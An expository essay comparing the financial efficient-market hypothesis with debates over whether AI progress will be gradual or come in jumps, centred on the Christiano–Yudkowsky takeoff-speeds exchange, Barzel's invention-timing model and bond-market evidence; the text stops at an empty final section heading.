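# The financial efficient-market hypothesis as an analogy for technological progress

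## Market efficiency in finance and the claim made about technology

In financial economics, the efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that asset prices reflect available information, so no one can use that information to earn predictable excess returns. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) reason about technology in the same way. They argue that if a large gain in capability were easy to achieve, a competitor would already have achieved it, so progress should come in small steps.

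Economists like to explain market efficiency with a joke. In the version in Malkiel's *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* (2003), a finance professor and a student come across a $100 bill on the ground. The student stops to pick it up, and the professor tells him not to bother, because a real one would be gone by now. In a 1993 textbook version, reprinted in *If it were a real $20 bill, someone would have picked it*, an economist concludes that the bill must be counterfeit.

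The joke makes better economic sense in the version where the professor concludes that the banknote is counterfeit. A banknote is worth the same to everyone, is easy to see, and takes almost no effort to pick up. Hundreds of people walk past on a busy street, so a real note doesn't lie there long, and something that still looks like one at the end of the day is more likely to be a flyer. The professor's reasoning is therefore usually sound, but it holds only as long as other people ignore it and keep bending down to check. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz later developed this oddity into a paradox.

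### Prices, arbitrage and the three forms

The price of an asset is the amount for which it changes hands now. What the asset is worth depends on payments that nobody has seen yet, so buyer and seller are both acting on a forecast. Suppose that well-informed people expect a share to be worth $110 in a year, and that 10% a year is the normal return on a share of that risk. The proper price today is then $100. If the share trades at $90, a buyer can expect to make about 22%, and the 12 points above normal are an excess return, meaning profit beyond what is normal for the risk taken. Traders who notice will buy, their buying pushes the price up, and at $100 there is nothing left to gain. This is arbitrage: trading against a mispricing for profit, which pushes the price back towards its proper value. (Textbooks often keep the word for trades that carry no risk at all. Most real ones carry some.)

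Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, the survey that fixed the vocabulary, gave the idea a mathematical form. In slightly simplified notation, let Φ be the information available today, r the return on an asset over the next period, and r* the normal return for an asset of that risk. The excess return is

z = r − r*

and the market is efficient with respect to Φ if

E[z | Φ] = 0.

Someone who trades on Φ will sometimes beat the normal return but cannot expect to beat it on average. Fama's three forms of the hypothesis differ only in what information Φ includes.

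In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices. One trading strategy that uses only this information is the filter rule, under which a trader buys a share once it has risen by a set percentage above its last low and sells once it has fallen by the same percentage from its high. Researchers who tested the rule on historical data found that filters with very small percentages earned more than holding the share. But they required such frequent trading that even the minimum fees paid by floor traders on the major exchanges would have eliminated the profit, and Fama did not think such a pattern was reason enough to reject efficiency.

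The semi-strong form adds all obviously public information, such as earnings reports and company announcements. Fama's main example is his study of stock splits with Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll. A split multiplies the number of shares without changing what the owners own, so it should not matter in itself. However, splits tend to come before good news. Of 940 splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959, 672 preceded a dividend increase larger than the exchange's average. Traders who bought when the split took effect and waited for the dividend did not, on average, beat the market, because the shares had already risen relative to the market in the months before the split. When the expected dividend increase did not follow, the price fell back. The price at the time of the split already included the dividend increases that buyers expected, and they had estimated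 the average size about right.

In the strong form, Φ includes what only a few people know. Fama did not expect this form to be literally true, and he gave two counterexamples. Specialists, the dealers who matched orders on the New York exchange, could see other traders' unfilled orders and apparently made money from this information. Company officers sometimes knew things about their own firms that the market did not. He was struck by how little the problem seemed to extend beyond these groups. Jensen had examined 115 mutual funds from 1955 to 1964 and found that their investors ended up with about 15% less, on average, than a mix of the whole market and a safe asset would have given them at the same risk. Even with the funds' estimated costs added back, their average advantage over that mix was 0.09% over the whole ten years.

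Malkiel uses a more modest definition, under which an efficient market does not let investors earn above-average returns without accepting above-average risks. Prices in such a market can still be badly wrong, as he thinks they were in the internet bubble of 1999 and early 2000, provided that nobody could reliably have profited from the error beforehand. It is therefore possible to believe that investors cannot beat the market while doubting that its prices are right. This distinction is easy to lose when the argument is applied to AI.

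### Why nobody can test efficiency on its own

The data do not include r*, the normal return in the formula above. An economist must choose a model of normal returns before measuring whether someone earned an excess return, so every test of efficiency is also a test of that model. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. In Walker's interview *Eugene Fama*, Fama explains that nobody can judge whether prices reflect information "unless you take a stance on what the price should be."

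Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates the problem with the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which a share's expected return depends only on its beta, a measure of how strongly the share moves with the market as a whole. Suppose that the shares of small companies earn more than their betas predict. Traders may have overlooked a bargain, or the extra return may compensate investors for a risk that beta fails to capture. The test rejects the joint hypothesis that the market is efficient and the model is correct, but it cannot show which part is wrong.

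A pattern like this is an anomaly, meaning that the standard account of risk does not explain it and traders could apparently have exploited it. Malkiel reports that when Fama surveyed studies of market reactions to company news in 1998, he found that many anomalies appeared under one model of normal returns but tended to vanish under another. Defenders of efficiency will find this reassuring, but a critic may reply that the hypothesis is hard to refute if they can change r* whenever the evidence goes against it.

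In *Frontiers of finance*, Farmer and Lo accept that market efficiency by itself is not a refutable hypothesis. One alternative they describe is to use it as a reference point and ask how efficient a market is. It is sensible to ask whether one refrigerator is more efficient than another, even though nobody expects either to be 100% efficient. The same approach seems right for AI research, where the question of efficiency will not have a yes-or-no answer either.

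### From traders to AI developers

Farmer and Lo also apply the classical hypothesis outside finance, to a biotechnology firm that hopes to develop a vaccine against AIDS. If the market for biotechnology were efficient in the classical sense, no such vaccine could ever be developed, because if it were possible, someone would already have done it. They call this conclusion absurd because it ignores how difficult research is and how long it takes. The same reasoning would rule out any new AI system if it made no allowance for cost and time.

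To be usable, the analogy must specify more carefully what in technology corresponds to what in finance. The central term is the overlooked gain, an improvement in capability or cost that no one made even though it was possible with existing knowledge and resources and was worth more than it cost to find. A simple change to a training method that any competent team could have tried last year, and that would have halved its costs, is probably an overlooked gain, while an undiscovered vaccine that needs ten more years of laboratory work is not.

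| In finance | In AI development | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Developer | Opening a brokerage account is cheap; training a leading AI system is not |
| Mispricing | Overlooked gain | A price can be too high or too low, while an overlooked gain is always something missed |
| Arbitrage | Research and investment | A trade takes seconds, a research project months or years |
| Excess return | Value of a gain beyond the cost and risk of finding it | Nobody has a standard model of the normal return on research |
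| Public information | Published papers and released systems | A paper may leave out the details that make a method work |
| Inside information | Unpublished methods and results | Law restricts trading on inside information, but a developer may freely use its own secrets |
| Short sale (a bet that a price will fall) | None | A sceptic can decline to join a research direction but cannot easily profit from its failure |
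| Price | None | Developers have share prices; their ideas do not |

The last row matters most because a research idea has no market price. In the $90 share example, even people who had never studied the company could learn from the price what informed traders thought the share was worth. Once enough traders had bought, the rise in price removed the bargain for everybody. If one developer discovers that a neglected training method works, the method remains just as useful to a rival who has never heard of it, but the rival has no price from which to learn of the discovery. Investors do value whole AI companies, but those valuations combine thousands of ideas with the companies' customers, staff and computing equipment.

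Cochrane (2013), in *Gene Fama's Nobel Prize*, describes efficiency in finance as a natural consequence of competition, relatively free entry and low costs of information. Free entry means that anyone who expects to profit from an opportunity can compete for it. None of these conditions involves a price, which is encouraging for extending the analogy to a field without prices. AI developers plainly compete, but it is much less clear whether entry is free and information costs are low, and much of the disagreement about the analogy is about those two conditions.

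The joint-hypothesis problem applies to technology almost unchanged, because nobody can say that a gain was overlooked without some view of what search normally costs and how often it fails. Suppose three researchers spend two months on an idea and halve the cost of training a system. If fifty teams tried comparable ideas and forty-nine got nothing, finding this seemingly overlooked gain took fifty projects, and the winners' profit may be no more than a normal return on a risky project. Farmer and Lo raise the same question about the vaccine, where billions in profit could count as "excess" or simply as the reward for competence and innovation.

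### Three claims under one name

At least three claims about AI go by the name of efficiency, and it is possible to hold any of them without the others.

One version of the claim is that no large, cheap gains are left. It comes directly from the banknote joke. A counterexample would have to be both large and cheap, so a great advance that took billions of dollars to find does not count, and neither does a free improvement of half a percent. People who conclude that progress will come in small steps most often rely on this version.

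Another claim is that returns to different research directions are equal at the margin. Suppose that the last million dollars a developer spent on better training data saved it $3 million, while the last million spent on redesigning its networks saved $1 million. The developer should then move money from design to data until an extra dollar buys the same improvement in either place. Equal returns can still be high. If the next million spent in any direction would return $3 million, the developer could still gain a lot by spending more.

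Both of these are analogies, but the remaining claim, that actual asset prices forecast AI, is ordinary finance because it concerns bonds and shares that people trade. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the argument with real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). Investors would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make them much richer soon, and even less if they expected it to kill them. In either case they would save less, so long-term real rates should be high. But 30- to 50-year real rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

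Later evidence makes bond prices harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields on US government bonds (the annual return to someone who buys at today's price) around major AI releases. Its revised sample covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about AI progress should raise long-term yields, but yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with forecasts for general AI moving earlier on Metaculus, a crowd forecasting site. Investors therefore seem to react to AI news even in a market with no direct connection to AI.

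It is less clear what investors have come to believe. In a standard model, the fall in yields around the average release would mean that investors either cut their expectation of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange, though not impossible, for good news about AI to make people more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI gains may go to wealthy households that save most of the money and buy safe bonds with it. Or AI may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer, an explanation associated with Howard Kung and James Paron. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which they co-wrote, questions whether the fall in yields is bad news for growth. *Market Beliefs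 about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) further complicates the interpretation with its finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Andrews and Farboodi say that their data cannot settle the matter. The joint-hypothesis problem arises again, even in one of the most liquid markets in the world, because inferring traders' beliefs from prices requires a model of how beliefs affect prices. Malkiel's caution also applies, since a market that nobody can beat may still be wrong about AI. Even correct bond prices would not show that developers had missed nothing, because prices can reflect everything that anybody knows about AI without reflecting a method that nobody has tried.

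### Continuous progress and jumps

Much of the interest in the analogy comes from a dispute about whether AI progress is continuous or comes in jumps. Progress is continuous when each new system is only modestly better than the best one shortly before it. A jump is a single advance worth years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the best score on a test has been rising by 10 points a year, a new system that beats last month's leader by one point continues the trend, while one that beats it by 40 points is a jump worth four years of progress.

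Christiano (2018) defended the continuous view in *Takeoff speeds* by arguing that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a more sudden change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes their debate and gives Christiano's measurable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

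Continuous progress can be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast but gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps. In Tom Davidson's model, the subject of that review, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

If progress is continuous, people will see and use systems almost as capable as the most dangerous ones before those arrive, and will have some chance to learn from what goes wrong. If it jumps, the last system anyone has experience with may be years behind the one they have to deal with.

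## The case that competition leaves no large, cheap gains in AI

The economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual AI progress in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to develop much as industry did, with many people improving many technologies over decades and building on earlier inventions. The steam engine led to the railway, for example, but industrialization didn't happen on a single day. A single team would then have little chance of getting far ahead, because most of what it used would come from other people. Hanson also expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

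Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took over the gradualist side of the debate and added an argument about profit that is much closer to the banknote joke.

### Half the money, six months earlier

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano imagines a developer who can raise $X to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He argues that six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much and trained a weaker AI that would still have transformed the world. That earlier developer would have had six months of enormous profits before the stronger system appeared. The investment would almost certainly have been worth making, so somebody would have made it.

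If $X is $10 billion, a $5 billion project six months earlier should already have been spectacularly profitable, and investors who could see this would have funded it. By the same reasoning, six months before that, $2.5 billion should have bought something a little less dramatic that still made a great deal of money. Repeating the step leads back to systems that earn ordinary profits, with no large gap along the way. When the final system is built, other AIs are already nearly as good, so its owner has only a small lead. Christiano makes the same point about military power. If an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, someone could have spent less money earlier to get a smaller but still large advantage, and used it to take the owner's assets.

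The argument depends on two claims about technology, that a slightly worse AI is easier to build and that it would have almost as large an effect. It also depends on a claim about markets, that somebody will notice the profit and go after it, as somebody would pick up a banknote lying on the ground. Yudkowsky rejects the claim about effects, since a nuclear pile just short of a chain reaction is almost the same machine as one just past that point but has almost none of the output. He also doubts that investors are so alert, given how late financial markets reacted to the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer.

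Human evolution is an awkward example for Christiano because humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees, their close relatives, do not. He replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could release abilities that had never been selected for. AI companies, however, are trying to improve their products, and as Astral Codex Ten puts his argument, they will make a trivial change if it would make their product ten times better. The same essay compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and goes from almost no sales to millions overnight, which could happen only if its chief executive had little interest in profit.

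In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this over several days of online chat. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its builders about batch normalization (a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a steady range during training). Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he did not expect it at the frontier, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. A team that adopts a trick it had missed may improve enormously and still only catch up with its rivals.

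He also gave a rough idea of how large a gain would surprise him. He would be surprised if research that cost $X produced something worth far more than $X, but not by a tenfold return on a project that somebody picked because it had worked. One successful project may have to pay for many failures, as in the earlier example of the fifty teams. A single brilliant result, however cheap, is therefore weak evidence against his view.

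### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky suggested, and Christiano agreed, that much of their disagreement was about whether advanced AI will look like an innovation or like an industry. Few people work on an innovation, and one good idea can transform it. An industry has many people and large budgets, and it progresses through many small improvements.

Yudkowsky and Christiano interpret the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane differently. Yudkowsky sees it as the first machine that could fly at all, with no earlier machine that flew 80% as well. Christiano emphasizes that engineers had to make it much better before it was important, and that aviation grew into an industry during that time. He also thinks the early airplane's lack of value is closely tied to the Wrights having so little competition. If he is right, the conditions that allow a jump usually also keep it from having much effect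 at first.

Christiano's argument rests on two general beliefs. He thinks it usually takes a lot of work to make something valuable, which he regards as a strong empirical fact about technology. He also thinks larger returns attract more people, which he regards as a slightly weaker fact about sociology. Each belief supports his case on its own. If valuable things take a lot of work, there are few easy gains to overlook, and if some do exist, the many people looking for them should find them.

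Christiano accepts that new methods appear, but he expects most of them to start out worse than the methods they will replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new method is already ahead, but in a large one, people usually invest heavily well before that, as he thinks they did with solar power, digital computers and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). A forecaster can then plot the progress of both methods as continuous curves and estimate when they will cross. Outsiders may still be surprised if a company puts twenty person-years into a project before announcing anything, but the company's own staff will have seen the progress. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer.

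Nuclear weapons are the historical case he finds hardest to fit, and he called them the outer limit of what looks plausible. The bomb was a jump in what one weapon could do, but the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. By his rough figures, the United States accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending at the time, so the bomb came from the country already spending the most on weapons. He also thought it would have taken a few more years, and tens of billions of dollars more, for atomic bombs to significantly improve destruction per dollar.

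In AI, Christiano saw no big jumps in translation, self-driving cars or image recognition, where many people worked and progress was slow and laborious. He did see jumps in areas where few people worked, but they usually stopped at a level of performance that was not very important. He thought this was also why so few people had worked on them.

A defender could make this claim unfalsifiable by saying, after any jump, that AI as a whole was crowded but the particular method behind the jump was not. Yudkowsky raised a version of this problem when he asked about an AI in an obscure part of the field, where one developer spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Christiano answered that we should look at how much people care about the task, not how many use the method. He would be surprised if a neglected method suddenly overtook the best existing one at something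 people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. Evidence could count against that claim, though someone would still have to decide, preferably beforehand, how much people cared about the task.

### AlphaZero and the trend in Go

The most detailed test in the exchange was the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the professional player Fan Hui and then Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Yudkowsky considered this a clear break in the trend, and Christiano examined the numbers.

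Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is a unit of handicap, an extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. In 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from more computing power. That gain roughly matched the trend, but AlphaZero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, then gained about eight more stones.

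Christiano's first estimate was that AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of schedule. He then redid the sum in Elo points, the rating scale that chess players use. AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

Only about five years had passed, which put the system 11 years ahead. At least two of those years came from more powerful hardware during play, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate the differences between strong programs. After weighing all this, his best guess was ten years, which he agreed was much more than his first figure.

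DeepMind's advance in Go equaled ten years of progress at the old rate, which is plainly a jump. Christiano thinks it still fits his view, because there had been extremely little investment in playing better Go. Zen, one of the earlier programs, was mostly the work of a single programmer, while DeepMind brought a large team and far more computing power. In his account, such a jump happens when the leading work in a field passes from an individual to a large laboratory, which can occur only once or twice in any field because the next competitor has to beat the large laboratory.

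This explanation is plausible, but it came after the event. Yudkowsky did not remember anyone in AI announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat the professionals. He also suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight to make the progress look smooth. Christiano could answer the second point because his graph of Go progress dated from 2014. But the graph only establishes the old trend, which AlphaZero far exceeded, and the claim that higher spending explains the difference still needs support. He said one could check this by estimating how Go strength depends on research spending and calculating how much the move from one programmer to a large team should have improved it. He admitted that his account was close enough to a prediction after the fact that he should not get much credit for it. Without an estimate of the effect of spending, AlphaZero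 is compatible with his view but does little to confirm it.

### Barzel's race to be first

Economists formally modeled this kind of competition long before the AI debate. In *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968), Yoram Barzel asked when a competitive market will introduce an invention and whether that is the best time.

In a simple version of the model, an invention costs C, which the inventor pays on the day of launch. From then on it yields a flow of benefits. The flow is b a year at launch and grows at a rate g, perhaps because the market for the invention is growing. Investors discount future money at a rate r, which is higher than g. At launch, the whole future flow is worth

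b / (r − g).

With free entry, the first firm to introduce the invention gets the benefits. A firm that waits for a large profit will lose the invention to one that is content with a smaller profit, which will lose it in turn to one that is content with less. The race ends at the earliest date on which the inventor breaks even. At that date b / (r − g) = C, so

b = (r − g)C.

Society would do better to wait. Delaying the launch by a year means going without that year's benefit, b, but it saves a year's interest on the cost, rC. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the interest saved is more than the benefit lost, so the best launch date comes when

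b = rC.

Take an invention that costs 100, with r = 10% and g = 5%.

| | Launch under free entry | Best launch for society |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit flow at launch | 5 a year | 10 a year |
| Value of all future benefits at launch | 100 | 200 |
| Cost | 100 | 100 |
| Surplus at launch | 0 | 100 |

A flow that grows at 5% a year takes about 14 years to double, so competition leads to the invention about 14 years too soon. Waiting would have produced a surplus of 100, worth 25 when discounted back to the earlier date, and the race to invent first destroys all of it.

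The zero is the important number for the analogy with finance. Under free entry, this invention never becomes an overlooked gain, because somebody takes it as soon as its value reaches its cost. Nobody gets rich from it either, because competitors use up its value in the race to be first, whereas in the banknote joke one lucky passer-by keeps the $100. As in Christiano's argument about $X, people act as soon as an opportunity is worth taking, long before it becomes spectacular.

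Barzel's result assumes that everyone knows about the opportunity and what it costs. If only one firm knows, it can wait without fear of rivals until the flow reaches 10 and collect the surplus of 100. For most of the 14 years before that, it could have launched at a profit without anyone outside the firm suspecting it. If nobody knows, the gain goes unclaimed, however large it becomes. The result also assumes that the firm can keep the benefits. If rivals can copy the invention and the first firm keeps only half of its value, it will not break even until the flow reaches 10, so in this example competition no longer makes it launch early.

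Supporters reply that heavily funded fields come close to Barzel's assumption about knowledge. Christiano thinks that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that a large improvement will take a lot of work. He thought deep learning was already fairly predictable in 2021, because each change to network design was having a smaller effect, and the total of many small effects is easier to predict than any one of them. He expected this to continue as the field grew. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if AI research spending went from $100 billion in all its history to $1 trillion in a single year, which would be something like DeepMind's arrival in Go on the scale of a whole industry.

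Money is no longer scarce, and the data-center revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia has grown enormously since the debate. But Nvidia also gives reason to doubt that competitors can enter a market freely. In 2021 Christiano believed that the company was selling its chips at a markup of about ten times, and he expected competitors to bring this down over the following years. He had already lost money on that opinion in relative terms, because his other semiconductor shares had risen 50% in a year when Nvidia's rose 70%, but he said he liked the bet even more for the next year. Revenue does not measure the markup, but a company whose sales have grown so much does not seem to be losing its market to cheaper rivals. Everybody in the industry could see this opportunity and roughly how large it was, but apparently they could not take it quickly.

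### How confident Christiano is

Christiano is less certain of his view than the argument about $X might suggest. Astral Codex Ten reports that he saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles in one year before any four-year doubling. In the discussions around the 2021 debate, he put the probability of the wilder kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines at 10–20%.

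A later comment under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 40–50%. The commenter adds that the chance of the most abrupt scenarios, which he calls "teleportation", has kept falling and is now below 10%. The two probabilities can move in opposite directions because output can take off quickly without a jump in technology.

The comment shows this with a model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. Four years before AI output reaches 100, it is only about 1. Total output rises from about 101 to 200 in those four years, which is a doubling if human output also grows slightly. The next year, AI output rises from 100 to 300 and total output doubles again, from 200 to 400. Tripling every year is therefore close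 to the dividing line. If AI output grows faster than that, the model counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though AI output follows one smooth curve throughout.

The comment's author wrote that the economic output of general AI systems was already more than tripling each year. He expected that the need for humans and AI to work together would slow the takeoff, perhaps enough to keep it on the slow side. Almost all of the probability he now gave to a fast takeoff was in worlds close to the line between slow and fast.

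## The case that markets give no reason to expect small steps

Yudkowsky accepts that markets are almost entirely efficient, in the sense that even the best trader makes a tiny fraction of what someone with a time machine could. But he objects that Christiano expects similar foresight from people who invest in AI, where conditions are much worse, and then expects that foresight to produce small steps. Yudkowsky denies that AI developers and investors take large gains as soon as they are worth taking. He also argues that even if they did, it would not follow that progress is gradual.

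### Evergrande, Covid and mortgages

On September 20, 2021, during the online debate, markets were falling sharply over Evergrande. Yudkowsky had read about the company's troubles several weeks earlier, and he wondered why traders had waited. If far-sighted firms will invest early in weak forms of advanced AI, as Christiano expected, then far-sighted fund managers should have sold or bet against Chinese shares as the bad news spread, and prices should have fallen gradually.

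The stock market has far more participants than the car industry or chipmaking and is far easier to enter, while AI is harder to enter than either industry. If wise investment smooths anything, it should smooth share prices. Yet Yudkowsky thought that traders had reacted late to Evergrande, Covid and the trouble in the mortgage market. If even stock traders can react late and prices can then swing wildly, he saw no reason why wise investment would force the effects of AI, which is not even an asset market, to arrive early and smoothly.

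Christiano replied the next day that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. He left readers to draw their own lesson, but by his figures the slow drift accounted for more of the fall than the sharp drop. Yudkowsky answered that a 2% move in world markets was close to noise, and that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

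Those wider swings are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if a company survives and $20 if it fails. Traders who put the chance of failure at 10% will pay $92. If news raises the chance to 50%, they will pay $60, so the price drops by more than a third even though nobody made a mistake. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this when he said that, if fast and rational traders ruled out a smooth decline, they should at least have moved sooner. But to show that they were late, he would need to know how likely they already thought a collapse was, and he can't learn that from having read about the company for weeks. Covid and mortgages may be better examples for him, and Christiano's figures have no bearing on either.

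Even if all three examples hold up, they only remove a reason to expect smooth progress and don't show that AI developers have missed anything large. Research is also slower than trading, which favors Christiano because it spreads progress out whether or not anyone acts wisely.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky had already written a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), about when it is safe to assume that someone would have taken an opportunity by now. He separates three properties that the banknote joke conflates.

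A price is efficient, in his usage, if nobody can tell from what is known whether it is too high or too low. His example is the price of Microsoft shares. (This sits a little awkwardly with his later complaint about Evergrande, though a market can be efficient nearly all the time and still fail now and then.)

A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from any errors in its prices. His example is housing. Someone may be quite sure that the houses in a city cost far too much, but houses are hard to sell short, so a sceptic can only decline to buy while the optimists keep bidding. Prices can therefore stay too high for years without offering anyone an easy profit. Underpriced houses are rare in the same city, because well-informed people with money can buy them.

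Adequacy is about benefits, not prices. A system is adequate if it leaves no large, cheap benefit unclaimed. Yudkowsky's example is medicine. Some treatments do vastly more good per dollar than others, but one might still hope that there is no well-known, unused way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each. If that hope is correct, medicine is adequate in this respect, however much money it wastes elsewhere.

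The book's best-known example of inadequacy is the Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky believed had created too little money for years, at an enormous cost to the Japanese economy. One committee controlled the policy, and no outsider could make a fortune by correcting it, so the fact that nobody had done so was not evidence that the bank was right.

Adequacy extends Malkiel's distinction between a market that nobody can beat and a market with correct prices. In AI too, if nobody is making easy money from neglected training methods, there may be no good ones, or there may be several known to people who cannot profit from them. A researcher who is sure that some method would halve the cost of training, but lacks the computing power to prove it, is in much the same position as the housing sceptic. Christiano's argument requires someone who can see a valuable gap, fill it and be paid for doing so.

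Yudkowsky's example from AI was machine translation. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on it, and that most of them were applying known techniques to another language or making a small change that beat the previous best result by 1.2%, which was enough for a publication. He suspected that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already contained enough information about language to support really good translation if somebody worked out how to extract it. He thought people could go on missing this indefinitely, because people in Silicon Valley did not find removing language barriers exciting.

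Christiano conceded that ten competent people could plausibly outperform Google Translate by a significant margin, and said he would have to study the economics before he knew how surprised to be. But he also asked why the same oversight would not affect the most powerful kinds of AI, so that they too arrived through slow, boring progress at Google. A large overlooked gain causes a jump only if somebody suddenly finds it, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to expect such a discovery more in advanced AI than in translation.

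### The AI research market

In the online discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that the dispute was about how efficient and accurate the "AI research market" is. On this reading, Christiano expects the path to advanced AI to be visible in advance, so investors will fund it and earn something like a normal return. Yudkowsky expects the decisive step to be a strange insight that nobody values properly before its discovery. Developers might then compete fiercely and spend freely but put nearly all the money into the wrong methods, in which case the market would not be efficient.

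Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, thought this framing showed that Christiano was wrong, and cited horse-breeding as an example. People spent fortunes over thousands of years on breeding faster horses, and since the mid-1800s breeders have raised their speed by about a quarter. Then came cars and aircraft, which were much faster. An investor a century ago who projected steady improvements in horse-breeding could have been right about horses and still failed to predict how transport would change.

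Christiano answered, as he had for solar power and computers, that people can usually watch the new method catch up. He thought plenty of bad cars came before good ones, though he said he knew little about that history. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the bad cars, arguing that a new method attracts less money while it is worse, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once people switch to it.

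The same commenter argued that surprises can matter even if they are rare, because a few inventions have most of the impact. Christiano had said it was not at all plausible that more than 30% of progress comes from methods that appear from nowhere and jump over the competition. The commenter was probably talking about the share of new technologies that make everything before them obsolete, which could be tiny, while Christiano was talking about a share of progress. If progress is measured by impact, Christiano's figure already includes rare but enormous inventions.

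He estimated that big jumps account for around 10% of algorithmic progress on problems that people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. If programs for some problem had become a million times faster, jumps would account for a factor of about four, and smaller improvements for the remaining factor of about 250,000. He offered this as a rough guess and said he did not know the subject deeply.

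A further comment distinguished how well a field searches from how easily its knowledge spreads. A researcher may have excellent reasons to believe in an unusual approach, but they may rest on years of specialized experience that she cannot quickly pass on to investors or the rest of the field. Even if everybody searched as well as physics allows, different groups would try different approaches, and some would know things that others did not. Progress might therefore not be smooth even under strong, well-directed competition, because one group's success could still come as a shock to everyone else.

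### Where a crowded field ends

Another participant in the discussion objected that Christiano's predictions about crowded and empty fields depend on how one defines the field. When the Wright brothers began, hardly anybody was working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Their airplane was either the sort of jump to be expected in an empty field or a counterexample from a crowded one, depending on which field one chooses. After a sudden leap in AI, somebody could likewise treat the method behind it, which the objector called "Technology X", as its own empty field.

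This objection also attacks the premise, by saying that nobody can tell whether the premise is true of AI until someone specifies what it refers to. Christiano had already suggested judging by how much people care about the task. He now added an argument from history. Anyone could tell the same story about an unknown Technology X in fusion, solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. If neglected approaches regularly leapt ahead, those industries should have had many such leaps, and he did not think they had. He also wanted a specific reason why AI would be an exception. He said one could give very strong arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to be one. The appeal to history is the better of his two answers because someone could check it by counting leaps, although whoever counted would still have to choose which industries to include.

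Startups are a harder case, since small companies sometimes beat large ones that had every incentive to get there first. For this reason, Yudkowsky thought the software industry between 1980 and 2000 falsified Christiano's view. One reply was to look at all startups, not just the winners. If startups as a group return 100% while the rest of the economy returns 5%, investors are missing something. If they return 10%, the few successes are just paying for the many failures. The objector answered that this concerns investors' expected returns, and that progress could still come in jumps.

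Another reply was that progress is jumpier in more narrowly defined fields, but that the relevant field for a project that might rival the rest of the world's output is the world economy. Startups are small on that scale, and none had become a trillion-dollar company in less than a decade. The objector accepted that averaging over a broad field smooths out progress, but asked how to weight the parts. The Manhattan Project may have been a small jump in military technology as a whole, but the part it advanced turned out to matter far more than most.

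The objector also suggested that Christiano might have cause and effect backwards, with smooth progress causing crowding rather than resulting from it. A field that offers many small, valuable improvements will attract a lot of people, because most of them can contribute something and get paid for it. A field whose progress depends on a few great ideas will stay small, because few people can have those ideas. The number of people now working on AI would then be evidence about the kind of progress AI is making today, but only weak evidence that no great idea lies ahead. This objection is compatible with efficiency, because progress may jump even if people go where the returns are.

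### When alert investors have nothing to buy

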